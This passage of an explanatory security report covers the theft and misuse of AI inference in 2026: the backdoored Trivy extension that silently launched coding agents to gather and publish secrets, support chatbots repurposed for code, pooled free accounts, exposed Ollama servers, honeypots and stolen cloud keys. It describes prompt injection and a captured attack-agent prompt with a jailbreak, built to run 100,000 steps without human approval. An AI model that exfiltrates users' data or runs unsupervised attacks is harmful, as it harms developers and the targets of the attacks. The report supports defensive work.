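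The Trivy case most resembles s1ngularity. Trivy scans software for security flaws, and attackers published altered versions of its editor extension on the OpenVSX marketplace. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353*, the US government's record of the incident, confirms that the code was designed to use a local coding agent to collect and send out sensitive information. According to grith's *AI Agent Backdoors Trivy Security Scanner, Weaponizes a VS Code Extension*, the code silently started Claude Code, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Kiro whenever a developer opened a project.

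The Trivy attackers relied on the agents far more heavily than the Nx attackers did. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), an entry in a database of malicious packages, describes a request for the agent both to gather the information and to publish it through GitHub. A refusal could therefore have stopped the theft altogether, whereas the Nx malware had a script that stole tokens whatever the agent did. According to the website Plushcap, which summarises an analysis by the security company Socket, the attackers presented the request as a forensic investigation, and no public repositories with the stolen data turned up. A large leak through GitHub is therefore unlikely, but this doesn't rule out that some agents sent data elsewhere.

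Other attackers target the agent's credentials instead. In October 2026, the security company Symantec warned about Aoki, a program that steals API keys and tokens from coding assistants including Claude and Gemini (Coker, 2026, *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*). Attackers can also use a fake or altered agent as bait. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes an extension that collected information about the developer's machine and tried to open a hidden remote connection to it.

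## Customer-service chatbots and free accounts turned into general model access

The Nx attackers had to get malware onto a developer's machine before they could use her agent. Other outsiders get free inference with much less effort from companies' public chatbots. In March 2026, people noticed that Pepper, Chipotle's ordering chatbot, would also write Python code. After a LinkedIn post about it, Chipotle stopped the bot from holding off-topic conversations, according to CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026).

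Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that one developer worked out how Chipotle's chatbot exchanged messages with the company's servers. Another, Rob Dezendorf, built that connection into an open-source coding agent, so that the chatbot would answer questions programmers typed into the agent. Dezendorf said the project began as a joke but appealed to programmers who can't afford heavy use of AI coding tools. By early June, Chipotle had changed its product to shut off the connection.

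Projects like this depend on an adapter, a program that translates between the chatbot's message format and the format that OpenAI's or Anthropic's customers use. Vercel's *Protecting against token theft* points out that someone only has to write the adapter once. Any standard coding tool can then use the chatbot as if it were an ordinary paid model.

### Why a support chatbot can write code

A support chatbot is usually a general language model with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company's server adds to every conversation. The system prompt tells the model to stick to the company's business but doesn't remove other abilities it learned in training, such as programming. The system prompt and the customer's message are both text, so a well-worded message can lead the model to ignore its instructions. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*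 (2026) argues that vendors can block particular tricks once they know of them, but that no general safeguard is possible with today's models.

Safety training doesn't help much either, because a request for Python code is harmless. The company has to set limits outside the model, such as a separate filter for off-topic messages or a cap on the length of answers. A cap of a few sentences would make a restaurant's chatbot nearly useless for programming but would hardly inconvenience a customer ordering lunch.

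A chatbot is more attractive to outsiders when they control more of the prompt. Vercel considers AI playgrounds, where visitors try out models, the most exposed because visitors can often choose the model and its settings as well. Support bots and documentation assistants are harder to use this way, but attackers have learned to bypass their instructions cheaply enough to resell the answers.

### An attack on Vercel's own chatbot

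On 12 April 2026, traffic to Vercel's documentation chatbot rose to about ten times its normal level, peaking at 1,300 requests a minute. Vercel calculated that serving requests at that rate would have cost more than $10,000 a day.

That works out to a little over half a cent per request. Vercel counted hundreds of thousands of bot requests over two days, so answering all of them would have cost between $1,000 and $5,000. The daily figure is based on the attack's peak rate, which did not last.

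Limiting requests per network address did not work because the attackers used residential proxies, which spread their traffic across ordinary household connections, so no single address sent enough to stand out. Requiring a login would not have worked much better, since an attacker can register throwaway accounts and send thousands of requests from each.

Vercel's answer is to check every request for signs of automation. Suppose a reseller charges 10% of the list price and getting past a check costs him one cent. On a request with a list price of half a cent, he earns about a twentieth of a cent. A check on every request would cost him 20 times what he earns, whereas a check once per session would cost him almost nothing per request because he could spread the cent over thousands of them.

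The same arithmetic suggests that this does not hold when inference is expensive, although Vercel thinks it does. The company says a single prompt to an agent on a leading model can cost $2. A reseller would earn 20 cents on that, so an obstacle costing him one cent would not deter him. Vercel also sells the bot detection it recommends. It says the product blocked more than 10,000 requests in the first minutes and that traffic was back to normal within 24 hours.

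### A count of 513 public projects

The Chipotle project was one of many. In November 2026, Hou and colleagues published a survey of open-source software that turns free access to AI products into an independent API. They call the practice LLM service freeloading, and a project must meet three conditions to count:

- It obtains free inference from a service through a website or app meant for that service's own users. The inference may come from a free tier, a trial, promotional credit or anonymous access.
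- It offers an API of its own, to which other programs can send requests.
- A request to that API sets off inference at the original service, and the result comes back through the API.

In the paper's notation, a project E qualifies if there is a service P, a channel c and an API address a for which FreeAccess(E, P, c), Expose(E, a) and Repackage(E, P, c, a) are all true. All three must hold on the same code path, so a program that uses a free chatbot for one purpose and resells a paid model for another does not qualify. The researchers also excluded authorised repackaging and projects that rely only on paid subscriptions, developer APIs or locally run models.

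The team began with 100 code repositories found by hand. Two researchers labelled 30 together to settle the rules, then each labelled the other 70 independently, with very high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.919, where 1 is perfect). Of the 100, 76 met the definition. The team used these to design a wider search of GitHub, which produced 5,032 candidates once they had removed duplicates and repositories that only listed links. Of these, 1,216 offered an API in one of the three common formats. OpenAI's coding agent Codex then traced where each project sent its requests, which left 767, and a check of the services' pricing pages cut this to 510.

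The researchers reviewed all 510 by hand and rejected only three. They also checked 100 of the repositories they had excluded and found two that belonged in the study. If that rate held across the roughly 4,500 excluded repositories, the search missed about 90 projects, though two cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Corrections and the addition of the first 76 brought the total to 513.

Developers created 477 of the projects (93.0%) in 2026, and nearly half of the total between August and October. The growth is probably real, but a search in late 2026 cannot find projects that their owners or GitHub had already deleted, so it undercounts those from earlier years.

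Many of the projects also drew little interest or further work. The median repository had one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, while the ten most popular had 89.0% of all stars. Copying was common, with 90 repositories sharing parts of their development history. Of 199 projects the team could follow for three months after the month of their creation, 110 had no further changes.

### How the projects reach a model

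The 513 projects contained 1,588 inference paths, each a route from the project's API through its code to a model and back. The paths led to 64 services, including Chipotle's Pepper, but nearly all the others were AI products in their own right, such as chat websites and coding assistants. Just over half of the projects could use at least one of the DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT chat websites.

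On 83.2% of the paths, the project's code sent the same network requests that the product's own website or app would send, without opening either. Another 14% worked through a browser, and 2% passed the prompt to the provider's own program. A provider therefore can't rely on restrictions built into its web page, because most of these projects never load it.

The code also has to make a chat website behave like an API. On half of the paths, it rebuilt the prompt or the conversation history to fit the product. On 210 paths, it converted the model's ordinary text into the structured tool calls that coding agents expect.

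Account selection or rotation appeared on 304 paths (19.1%). A project with this feature stores credentials for several accounts and chooses among them, so it can use several free allowances. This helps only operators who have several accounts, and the code does not show how many operators do.

Hou and colleagues followed two projects in detail. The first used ChatGPT's website, which answers some questions for visitors who have not signed in. The project sent each request as an anonymous visitor, collected the answer as it arrived and returned it in the standard API format. No account was involved, so OpenAI's records would have shown another visitor and could not have linked the request to the wrong customer.

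The second project managed a pool of free accounts for Antigravity, Google's coding product. It issued its own keys to users and ran each request through a component of Google's software, using the first account with some allowance left. Google's records would show a series of accounts, each within its limit.

Public code cannot show how much traffic these projects carry. A project with thousands of stars may have few regular users, and an obscure copy may serve a busy commercial site. Hou and colleagues therefore do not estimate how many people are involved or how much the practice costs providers, and they warn that their count does not establish how common it is. The count also excludes services that keep their code private.

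Companies that handle sign-ups and payments have better evidence. Hou and colleagues cite an analysis by the payments company Stripe, which suspected multiple-account abuse in 7.4% of customer sign-ups at AI companies. They also cite a case in which attackers opened thousands of accounts at Kilo Code, a coding-agent company, to collect free credits, then sold the accounts or used them to serve paying customers.

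### Poison Claude

The number of users is roughly known for one commercial service, Poison Claude. *Free tokens for sale*, published in August 2026 by Okta, a company that sells login systems, describes the site, which offered Anthropic's models at 5–15% of the official price. Its operators openly explained the discount. AWS was giving new customers $100 in credit that they could spend on AI models, and Poison Claude pooled accounts with this credit. Customers paid in cryptocurrency, received a key and changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to send requests to Poison Claude. The service then forwarded each request through one of its accounts.

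An address that Poison Claude's operators had left open showed 881 users, 872 of them active. "Active" probably means that a customer's access was still switched on, since it is unlikely that 99% of customers had used the service recently. Either way, Poison Claude was a small business. Okta found more than half a dozen similar advertisements, which it considers a fraction of the market.

If a pooled account held $100 of credit and the operators sold it at 5–15% of list price, they would earn $5 to $15. Amazon offered another $100 for completing certain activities, which would raise the maximum to about $30. The business therefore worked only if accounts were very cheap to open or buy. Okta thinks the operators probably obtained them through fraudulent registration, but it did not observe this directly.

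Customers took a risk as well, because every prompt passed through the operators' system, and the operators could read, keep or sell it. Services of this kind may also advertise a leading model and deliver a cheaper one.

Okta reported Poison Claude to Anthropic and to Cloudflare, whose network hid the site's location. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the main site, but by mid-July it had declined to act against a second address the service used.

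Okta's evidence of mass registration comes from another company, an AI video provider that offers a free trial. It recorded more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 network addresses. The August report dates them from June 2023 to July 2026, which would be about 90 a day. Okta's follow-up, *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), puts them all within one month of 2026, which would be about 3,500 a day. The year 2023 in the August report may be a misprint. Neither report gives the number of attempts that succeeded.

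### Theft or a breach of terms

The Chipotle case involved no stolen password, and Poison Claude may have used accounts that were in no one else's name. Both still count as hijacked inference, but unlike the theft of a key, neither leaves an account holder with an unexpected bill.

The lawyers who spoke to Gizmodo thought it highly unlikely that the Chipotle project broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Pepper was free and open to the public, and using it for code required no break-in. Joseph DeMarco, who specialises in cybercrime, compared it to taking too many free samples in a supermarket. Chipotle might sue for breach of its terms, which limit changes to the service. But the law professor Yafit Lev-Aritz said damages would be hard to quantify because the use hardly affected the company's costs. She saw a greater legal risk in Dezendorf's public invitation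 to do the same to other companies' chatbots, because it could help prove intent.

The terms of most AI services forbid something these projects do. Hou and colleagues found terms for 62 of the 64 services, and 58 of those explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices they examined. Their table also counts conditional restrictions, such as a ban on commercial resale that does not cover free sharing.

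| Practice | Services that restrict it, out of 62 |
|---|---|
| Automated access, for example by a script | 57 |
| Passing the service on to other people or programs | 50 |
| Evading usage limits | 49 |
| Sharing an account | 48 |
| Using several accounts or claiming free allowances repeatedly | 35 |

Using a service in a way its terms prohibit is not necessarily theft. If a programmer uses her own free account through unofficial software and stays within her allowance, the provider supplies no more inference than it offered her and correctly records her as the user. It may lose some advertising revenue or a chance to sell her a subscription. "Breach of terms" fully describes what she did, and calling it theft would be a stretch.

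The argument is much weaker for a pool of accounts. When a provider limits each person to a small free allowance, an operator who rotates through 50 accounts takes inference that the provider did not offer him. His requests pass only because the provider checks each account separately. If he also registered with false identities, he obtained the credit by deception. Pooling accounts multiplies a provider's losses, yet it is the practice that the fewest services restrict in their terms.

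Pooling also hides the end user, whether or not the access was stolen. A provider that finds one of Poison Claude's accounts being used to write phishing emails can close the account, but it cannot tell which of several hundred customers asked for them, and that customer's next request will go through another account.

One vendor told Okta that a newly created account was better than a hacked one because it was less likely to be shut down. The vendor had a record of cheating customers, but the reasoning is sound. The owner of a hacked account may see the bill and complain, whereas only the provider can notice the misuse of a fake one.

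### Checks on new accounts and on their use

Each pooled account earns its operator very little, so anything that makes accounts more expensive should hurt the business. Okta recommends that AI providers require new users to sign up with a passkey, a login credential tied to a device. It has not yet seen a passkey used in any sign-up fraud it tracks, though that may only be because few services require them. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would ask some new users for an identity document and a live selfie. These are harder to fake in bulk, but requiring them also turns away honest customers who object.

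Okta also advises providers to replace permanent keys with short-lived tokens. These protect well against theft but do little against an operator who controls the accounts and can request new ones as needed. Hou and colleagues found code that renews credentials on 125 of their paths.

The researchers reported all 513 projects to GitHub, which had already put malware warnings on two of the pages, and notified the 64 services. Their advice to the services covered use as well as registration. They recommended checking a user's right to free access at the point of inference, limiting the reuse of credentials and looking for coordinated use of free allowances. The Antigravity project, for example, used its accounts in order, moving to the next when one ran out. A provider that compared accounts might see dozens of them reach the limit one after another, each starting as the last one stopped, even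 though each account viewed separately would look like an ordinary free user reaching the limit.

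## Unprotected model servers and the attack agent that ran on them

Poison Claude's operators had to keep opening accounts because Anthropic's models answer only requests with a valid credential. Thousands of privately run model servers don't require one. In October 2026, Symantec reported that somebody had built an attack agent to run on such servers, using their owners' models for planning.

Most research on open servers concerns Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware, which has no built-in login. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ollama in the Wild* that a normal installation accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, so the missing login does no harm at first. The risk comes when the owner wants to use the model from another computer. Ollama's official package for the container system Docker opens the program to every network the machine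 is on, and users following many online tutorials do the same. Without a firewall, those networks can include the internet.

Companies also expose gateways, which pass staff requests on to several model providers and hold the company's API keys. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that LiteLLM, a popular gateway, accepts connections from any address by default and checks keys only if the operator has set a master key. A stranger who finds an open gateway can use the commercial models that the company pays for, whereas an open Ollama server gives access to its owner's hardware.

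### The agent in Symantec's honeypot

In the summer of 2026, a Symantec honeypot that imitated an unprotected AI service received the complete instructions for an attack agent. According to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026), the agent's operators expected a live model to carry them out.

The hijacked server supplies only the model, and the software that runs the tools is elsewhere, usually on the operator's computers. Zenity Labs notes that these servers keep no memory between requests, so the software has to send the instructions, the list of tools and the results so far at every step. A decoy server can therefore capture all of this from a single request, without running a model.

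The captured instructions came with about 74 tools for scanning the internet, breaking into common web frameworks, copying exposed databases and controlling a botnet. They directed the model to run for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval, finding targets, stealing credentials and installing mining software. They also included a jailbreak meant to keep a commercial model from refusing, which suggests the operators hoped to reach companies' gateways as well as open-weight models.

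This evidence does not show that an attack took place. The honeypot ran nothing, so the agent could not take its first step there. The 100,000 steps are a limit the operators set, not a count of steps the agent took. Neither Markovic nor Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, names a victim or reports a completed run on another server. The agent may well have worked elsewhere, since its operators sent a full working prompt rather than just a test question, but that is a guess.

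A day later, the model received a request from a different address to decode a script for installing mining software. The honeypot did not run that script either.

These two requests were unusual. The honeypot logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, and most of them were searches for models, attempts to use stolen API keys or probes for configuration files. The total runs from the honeypot's launch to Symantec's report on 21 October. Neither article gives the launch date, so a daily rate cannot be calculated.

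Symantec's researchers told Poireault that none of the agent's techniques were new. They think the danger comes from combining them, because an operator with little skill can give the model a goal and leave it to work. The operator still has to find a model good enough to plan a long attack, and many open servers run small ones.

### Attack tools that other researchers caught

Sysdig had watched a similar tool that June. Clark (2026) reports in *LLMjacking evolved* that on 12 June someone used an open Ollama server for about eight and a half hours to make the decisions for an automated hacking tool. The tool identified software on a target, matched it to known flaws, wrote attack code and searched captured files for passwords. The operator added and rewrote stages during the day, then returned on 14 June with the enlarged version.

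All the targets were on private networks. Some were practice applications that the operator had apparently set up himself, and others were in an address range used by HackTheBox, a training service for security testers. Clark concludes that the tool's purpose is unclear and might be legitimate, though taking the computing power was not.

The tool also requested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models by names that Ollama does not use. Clark infers that the operator had taken a tool that could run on paid services and pointed it at a free server.

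Zenity Labs describes three more operators, who sent agents to its decoys in March 2026. One supplied definitions for 150 hacking tools but no target. Another connected OpenAI's coding agent with instructions apparently written for reverse-engineering websites, then sent only test messages.

The third operator named a real target, a French auction site. The operator was using Strix, a known AI tool for penetration testing, in which security testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Repeated commands to try again suggest that a person was directing it. Zenity Labs says its sensors blocked the attempt before it finished.

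The Strix prompt was 140,000 characters long and called for at least 2,000 steps. At roughly four characters per token, sending it 2,000 times would use 70 million input tokens. The input alone would cost $560 at AWS's 2024 price for Claude 2. An operator who tries many targets, mostly without success, has a clear reason to want someone else to pay.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Other people look for open servers to sell access to them. Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, ran a honeypot for 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026 and recorded 35,000 sessions. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) trace part of this traffic to an online marketplace that offered access to more than 30 model providers at 40–60% below the official price.

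They describe a supply chain with three stages. Bots search the internet for open AI servers and list them. Computers linked to the marketplace then test the servers with placeholder keys, check which models they offer and rate the quality of the answers. The marketplace sells access to the servers to customers it finds on Discord and Telegram.

On average, the tests came two to eight hours after public scanning activity. Cohen and Fogel think the operation either monitors results from public search engines for internet-connected devices, such as Shodan and Censys, or does its own scanning. Both explanations fit the delay, and neither requires the people scanning to be working with the people selling.

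There is good evidence that the marketplace's operators tested the honeypot, but weaker evidence of where they got the access they sold. Cohen and Fogel do not report a paying customer's request reaching the honeypot, and an ordinary Ollama server could not have supplied the commercial models on offer. Access to those models would have had to come from open gateways or another source, such as the trade in stolen keys.

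The 35,000 sessions also include traffic unrelated to the marketplace's own campaign. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for MCP servers. These servers may connect a model to a firm's files, databases or cloud accounts, so an intruder may want one as a way into the firm rather than for inference. Pillar Security found no confirmed link between the two campaigns.

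### Four decoys over twelve weeks

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) provides a more systematic record. The researchers built four imitation Ollama servers with no model behind them. Two gave fixed responses. The other two kept track of what each visitor had done and could do simple sums or repeat a phrase. One of each type ran in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and one of each on a university network. To make the decoys convincing, the researchers copied the delays of a real server, including the 52 to 54 seconds it took to switch models.

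The decoys ran from 29 June to 20 September 2026 and received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. Of these requests, 79% were only for the server's version or its list of models, 19% were for output from a model, and just over 1% were attempts to download, create, upload or delete a model.

Shodan and Censys send lookups to build their indexes, and a thief sends the same lookups to find a server worth using, so lookups alone are not enough to identify an attacker. Elzer and colleagues therefore look for requests that go beyond routine scanning, rather than treating all traffic that reaches a decoy as malicious. Examples include a model name that is really the path to a password file, or a model configuration that contains mining software. This method identifies kinds of attack but does not count attackers.

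Even some of the apparent attacks are ambiguous. One sender tried a list of known Ollama flaws and gave "attacker.example.com" as the address for stolen data. That address is a placeholder and could not have received any data, so the sender was probably running a test program.

Very few of the requests for output would have produced anything useful to a thief. About three-quarters were sums, greetings, or instructions to repeat or reverse text. Only 51 were for computer code, and 19 were for harmful material such as drug recipes. But some senders offered the model tools for reading and writing files, which suggests they wanted to use it in an agent.

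Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use the decoys to attack a third party, although the decoys were running in the same summer that Symantec captured its agent. Such agents may be rare, or their operators may have tested the decoys and left. Asking a server to do a sum is a quick way to find out whether a real model is answering, and the two simpler decoys would have failed that test.

### How many servers are open

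In January 2026, Censys and SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, published the best-known count, *Silent Brothers*. It reports 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. Most did not stay online for long. The scans found 36% of the hosts only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three-quarters of all observations.

Xu and colleagues scanned almost every day from February 2025 to February 2026 and found 152,137 addresses in total. Only 16,059 were live on the last day, and the daily average was 13,254. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. The total can also include the same server more than once, because a machine is counted again when its address changes. A thief looking for a model today would therefore have closer to 16,000 servers to choose from than 175,000.

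The daily number of exposed servers grew by 53% over the year, with about 770 new addresses appearing each day and a similar number dropping out. Warning individual owners would do little when the servers change this quickly. Xu and colleagues instead recommend safer defaults and alerts from hosting companies, ten of which account for 47% of the exposure they measured.

Both counts are limited to Ollama. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), a study of 15 kinds of model-serving software, found 320,102 publicly reachable services, according to Hammouchi and Lenzini's *InferD* (2026). But a reachable service may still require a login. The study reports that many of the services refused requests or returned errors, and that ComfyUI, a program mainly used to generate images, had a response rate of 11.2%.

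SentinelLABS also found that more than 48% of the hosts it studied advertised tool calling, and it interprets this as a sign that they can run code and reach other systems. That probably overstates the danger to the owners' own systems, because Ollama lists tool calling for any model that can produce requests for tools, whether or not the owner has connected any. But this feature is enough for an attack agent, because the operator supplies the tools. If the same share applied to the servers live on the last day of Xu and colleagues' study, about 7,700 could have supported such an agent.

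Far fewer servers would have run the attack agent well. The model that Xu and colleagues saw most often, smollm2:135m, is only 271 megabytes and would be of little use for planning a break-in. In the SentinelLABS data, the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, which suits ordinary hardware but is far below the leading models. Writing spam and phishing emails takes less ability, so it is a more realistic use for most of these servers.

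### Why no provider can step in

A provider can still filter and log requests sent with a stolen key, and it can close the account. The developer of an open-weight model receives neither the prompts nor the answers and has no account to close.

Only the owner could do these jobs, and an owner who left a server open by accident is probably not watching it. Clark expects such an owner to notice a heavier load on the machine and perhaps an open port, but not the attack the model is planning. Ollama servers also have no per-token charge, so the owner does not get the unexpected bill that can alert the victim of a stolen key.

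The model's training to refuse harmful requests is the only safeguard left, and an outsider may be able to remove it. Ollama's interface lets anyone who can reach it download another model onto the server. Elzer and colleagues recorded 501 attempts to download "abliterated" models, which are versions altered so they no longer refuse. Requests for harmful material were rare by comparison, so most of these attempts may have been tests of what the server allowed.

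Internet and hosting companies can sometimes cut off a server, but they have to know who runs it. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16–19% of the hosts it studied, and many others were on home connections, where only the household controls the machine.

With a gateway, a provider does receive the requests, and any ban would fall on the account's owner, as with a stolen key. The same can happen with Ollama, which can forward requests to cloud models. In the OllamaDrama study, more than 9,600 of the requests for output specified a cloud model. The owner of a real server with a paid account could have been charged for them.

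Attackers may also steal the keys themselves through an open gateway. Three sources sent Hammouchi and Lenzini's honeypot 601 requests containing a program to collect credentials, including keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. The program would have returned the credentials in the gateway's ordinary reply, so a firm that watched only for unusual outgoing connections would have missed the theft.

### What honeypots show about frequency and intent

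A honeypot has no legitimate users, so researchers don't have to separate hijackers from customers. It also records exactly what each sender wrote. Symantec's decoy therefore proves that someone built an agent to run on strangers' models, which researchers could not have proved by counting open servers.

It cannot reveal how often this happens on real servers. The totals from different honeypots do not even measure the same thing:

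| Honeypot | Period | Traffic recorded | Most common activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | Until October 2026 | Over 127,000 requests, tens of thousands of addresses | Searches for models, stolen keys and configuration files |
| Pillar Security | 40 days, December 2025 to January 2026 | 35,000 sessions | Searches for MCP servers, by late January |
| Elzer and colleagues | 84 days, June to September 2026 | 290,887 requests, 2,793 addresses | Lookups of models and versions |
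| Hammouchi and Lenzini | Eight weeks, May to July 2026 | 24,192 requests, 2,342 addresses | Lookups of models and the server's front page |

ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) describes another set of honeypots, run by the company GreyNoise, which logged 91,403 "attack sessions" in about four months. A session may contain one request or hundreds. GreyNoise's analysts judged that the traffic was mainly reconnaissance, so the word "attack" in the headline is misleading.

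A few busy senders can also dominate the totals. In the OllamaDrama study, one address sent 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of everything the four decoys received. Over the same 84 days, the busiest decoy recorded 156,169 requests and the quietest 20,465. A study that ran only one of these decoys could have reported either total. Hammouchi and Lenzini used a single decoy, and they call their deployment a test of the equipment and make no claims about the wider internet. In their data, 71% of the addresses sent only one request.

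Decoys without a model probably miss the most serious users. Hammouchi and Lenzini expect only a small minority of traffic to test whether a server can reason. But more than half of the requests for output in the OllamaDrama data were arithmetic problems. Anyone who checked the answer before sending valuable work would have skipped a decoy that got it wrong, so the lack of real work in the decoys' logs is weak evidence that real servers aren't being used for it.

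Intent is clearest when a request names a target, as the Strix prompt did, but most requests don't. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, repeatedly found the title question in his honeypot's logs. He thinks the people sending it are looking for open models to use, not necessarily to break into anything. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a group that ran five agents and turned to an open server after using up its paid credit. That is compute theft, but the group may have been doing ordinary work.

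Some people who send requests to these servers may not know that they are using them without permission. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* summarises a case from August 2026 in which someone had listed a honeypot among "free" model services. The honeypot then received a real coding session, including its history, the contents of folders and a list of the user's tools. The programmer, who may have thought the service was legitimate, had sent private work to a stranger's machine.

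The contents of a request may also identify its sender better than a network address can. The agent that contacted Zenity Labs' decoy through OpenAI's coding software sent a GitHub username and a project name, which the researchers traced to a likely operator.

More decoys in more places would give steadier figures, but they would still count only attempts. Counting successful hijackings would require logs from real servers, and many of the people who left those servers open probably kept none.

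## Stolen cloud credentials resold as cheap subscriptions

Strangers' open servers mostly run small models. Anyone who wants to sell access to the leading models needs an account that a provider will accept, and one way to get one is to steal a company's cloud credentials. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) described several such thefts that Mandiant investigated that year. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. In some cases, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access.

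### How the credentials leaked

Most of the intruders started with an exposed or stolen cloud credential, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). It could be an employee's active login session, a GitHub token or the key to a service account, an account used by software rather than a person. The credential need not be related to AI, because intruders may be able to use it to grant themselves access to the models.

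A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 did this with a misconfigured service account key and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. It also operated a web page that posed as a portal for joining a group of AI users. The page sent visitors to the real AI service, then had them copy a block of data from the service and paste it into the page. The data contained an access token, which proves that its holder has already logged in, so the group needed neither the password nor the second login step.

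Another group collected companies' API keys from public GitHub repositories and tested each one by asking a model for a single token of output. The security engineer Marc David (2026) notes that the victims' detection tools missed these tests. A spending alert wouldn't have caught them either, because a one-token answer costs almost nothing. Other intruders used employees' cloud credentials to generate new access keys. Some used a stolen GitHub token to read a company's private code and then apparently exploited a flaw in one of its web applications.

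Once inside, the intruders searched code, logs and databases for more credentials and set up ways to return. A victim who notices the bill and revokes the key behind it may therefore still have an intruder in the network.

### Services the victims had never switched on

In several incidents, intruders switched on an AI service that the victim had never activated and ran up charges on it, as Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. David gives the examples of Amazon's Bedrock, which offers models from many developers, and Google's Gemini API. The security company Fortinet makes the same point in an advisory, reposted by Red Sky Alliance, that lists "any organization with AWS accounts" as potentially affected.

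A firm that has never used AI has no normal usage to compare with an intruder's, and probably nobody monitoring it. But the first activation of a model service is rare and stands out in the records, and Google advises firms to treat an unauthorised one as a critical incident.

In 2024, Sysdig saw intruders activate models by listing those on offer and then requesting access to the ones they wanted. Sysdig concluded that leaving a model switched off should not count as a security measure, since someone with enough permissions can switch it on. Some intruders also deleted the setting that stores prompts and answers, so the victim could still count the calls but not see what the intruder had asked.

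One intruder in Mandiant's cases used a method the investigators call "burn and rotate". He created service accounts, used them briefly and deleted them, while watching the cloud provider's billing page to see how much he was costing the victim. Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, explains that new accounts helped such attackers get around rate limits. Rotating accounts also slows the response, because a defender who traces a burst of requests may find that the account behind it no longer exists. The thefts stop only when the defender revokes the more powerful credential that the intruder uses to create new accounts.

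### Jet Night and the LLM Mixers

Google's investigators noticed that some criminals break in and others turn the access into money, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). The second group runs relays that Google calls LLM Mixers. A Mixer pools stolen keys from many victims, measures how much each customer uses and hides where requests come from. If one victim revokes a key, the Mixer can switch to another.

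The best-documented example is Jet Night, which advertised unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. Duggan puts the legitimate equivalent at $100 to $250. Google believes that Jet Night depends on stolen keys to make a profit. The service has posted outage notices on its Telegram channel. This is consistent with losing supply when victims notice the theft, but legitimate services also have outages.

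A case from Wiz shows what can happen to a key between its theft and its use. At least nine platforms for AI developers disclosed break-ins in October 2026. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) follows two companies' keys that leaked through one of them. Within 30 minutes of the theft, somebody tested each key with a single request, as part of a one-minute sweep of keys from several organisations. Over the next few days, each key received only 14 to 120 calls a day. The calls on the two keys came about a minute apart, which suggests that one program was checking whether both still worked.

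Four days after the first test, someone checked which models one of the keys could use. Requests began a few hours later and reached about 800,000 in 30 hours, roughly 90% of them successful, before the key was shut off. Read and McCarthy do not identify who received the answers, but the pattern suggests that thieves stockpile keys and check them regularly until they have a use for them.

Some keys go on sale much faster. Unit 42 has responded to cases in which attackers found an exposed credential and connected it within minutes to a resale gateway, which Unit 42 calls a transfer station. It warns that an attacker who takes over a privileged developer account can also remove its billing limits and switch off its usage alerts.

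### One case or two

Coverage of Google's report describes a burst of more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and a bill of almost $1 million, which probably belong to the same case. Duggan, who read the full report, attributes both to Jet Night and a single victim. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in 8 hours"), also reports them together, and David lists the calls among Google's findings on Jet Night. Sugue presents them as separate cases, perhaps because the calls appear in a paragraph about how fast the costs can grow.

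Even so, the victim probably did not lose $1 million in eight hours. The calls came at about 17 a second, so they would have had to average $2 each to cost that much on their own. Vercel gives $2 as the price of a single expensive prompt to an agent, and Unit 42's figures imply a much lower average. Unit 42 reports that transfer stations can make tens of millions of calls a day at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is a few cents a call at most.

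Google's figures also suggest that the bill covers a longer period that included the eight-hour burst. Google described the worst daily losses as "exceeding $100,000", and it would probably have given a much higher figure if one of Mandiant's clients had lost almost $1 million in a working day. If each call cost seven cents and the rate of 17 a second continued around the clock, the victim would owe about $100,000 a day, or $1 million in about ten days.

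A rate of 17 calls a second does not require many customers. A coding agent may send a new request every few seconds while it works. If each agent sent one every ten seconds, about 170 running at once would reach that rate. Read and McCarthy recorded a surge that averaged seven calls a second, and the largest burst Sysdig saw in 2024 averaged between five and six.

### What a reseller earns

An honest reseller would need to sell about 16,700 monthly subscriptions at $60 to cover a $1 million bill, and would break even only if the average customer used no more than $60 worth of tokens a month. Jet Night may have had far fewer than 16,700 customers.

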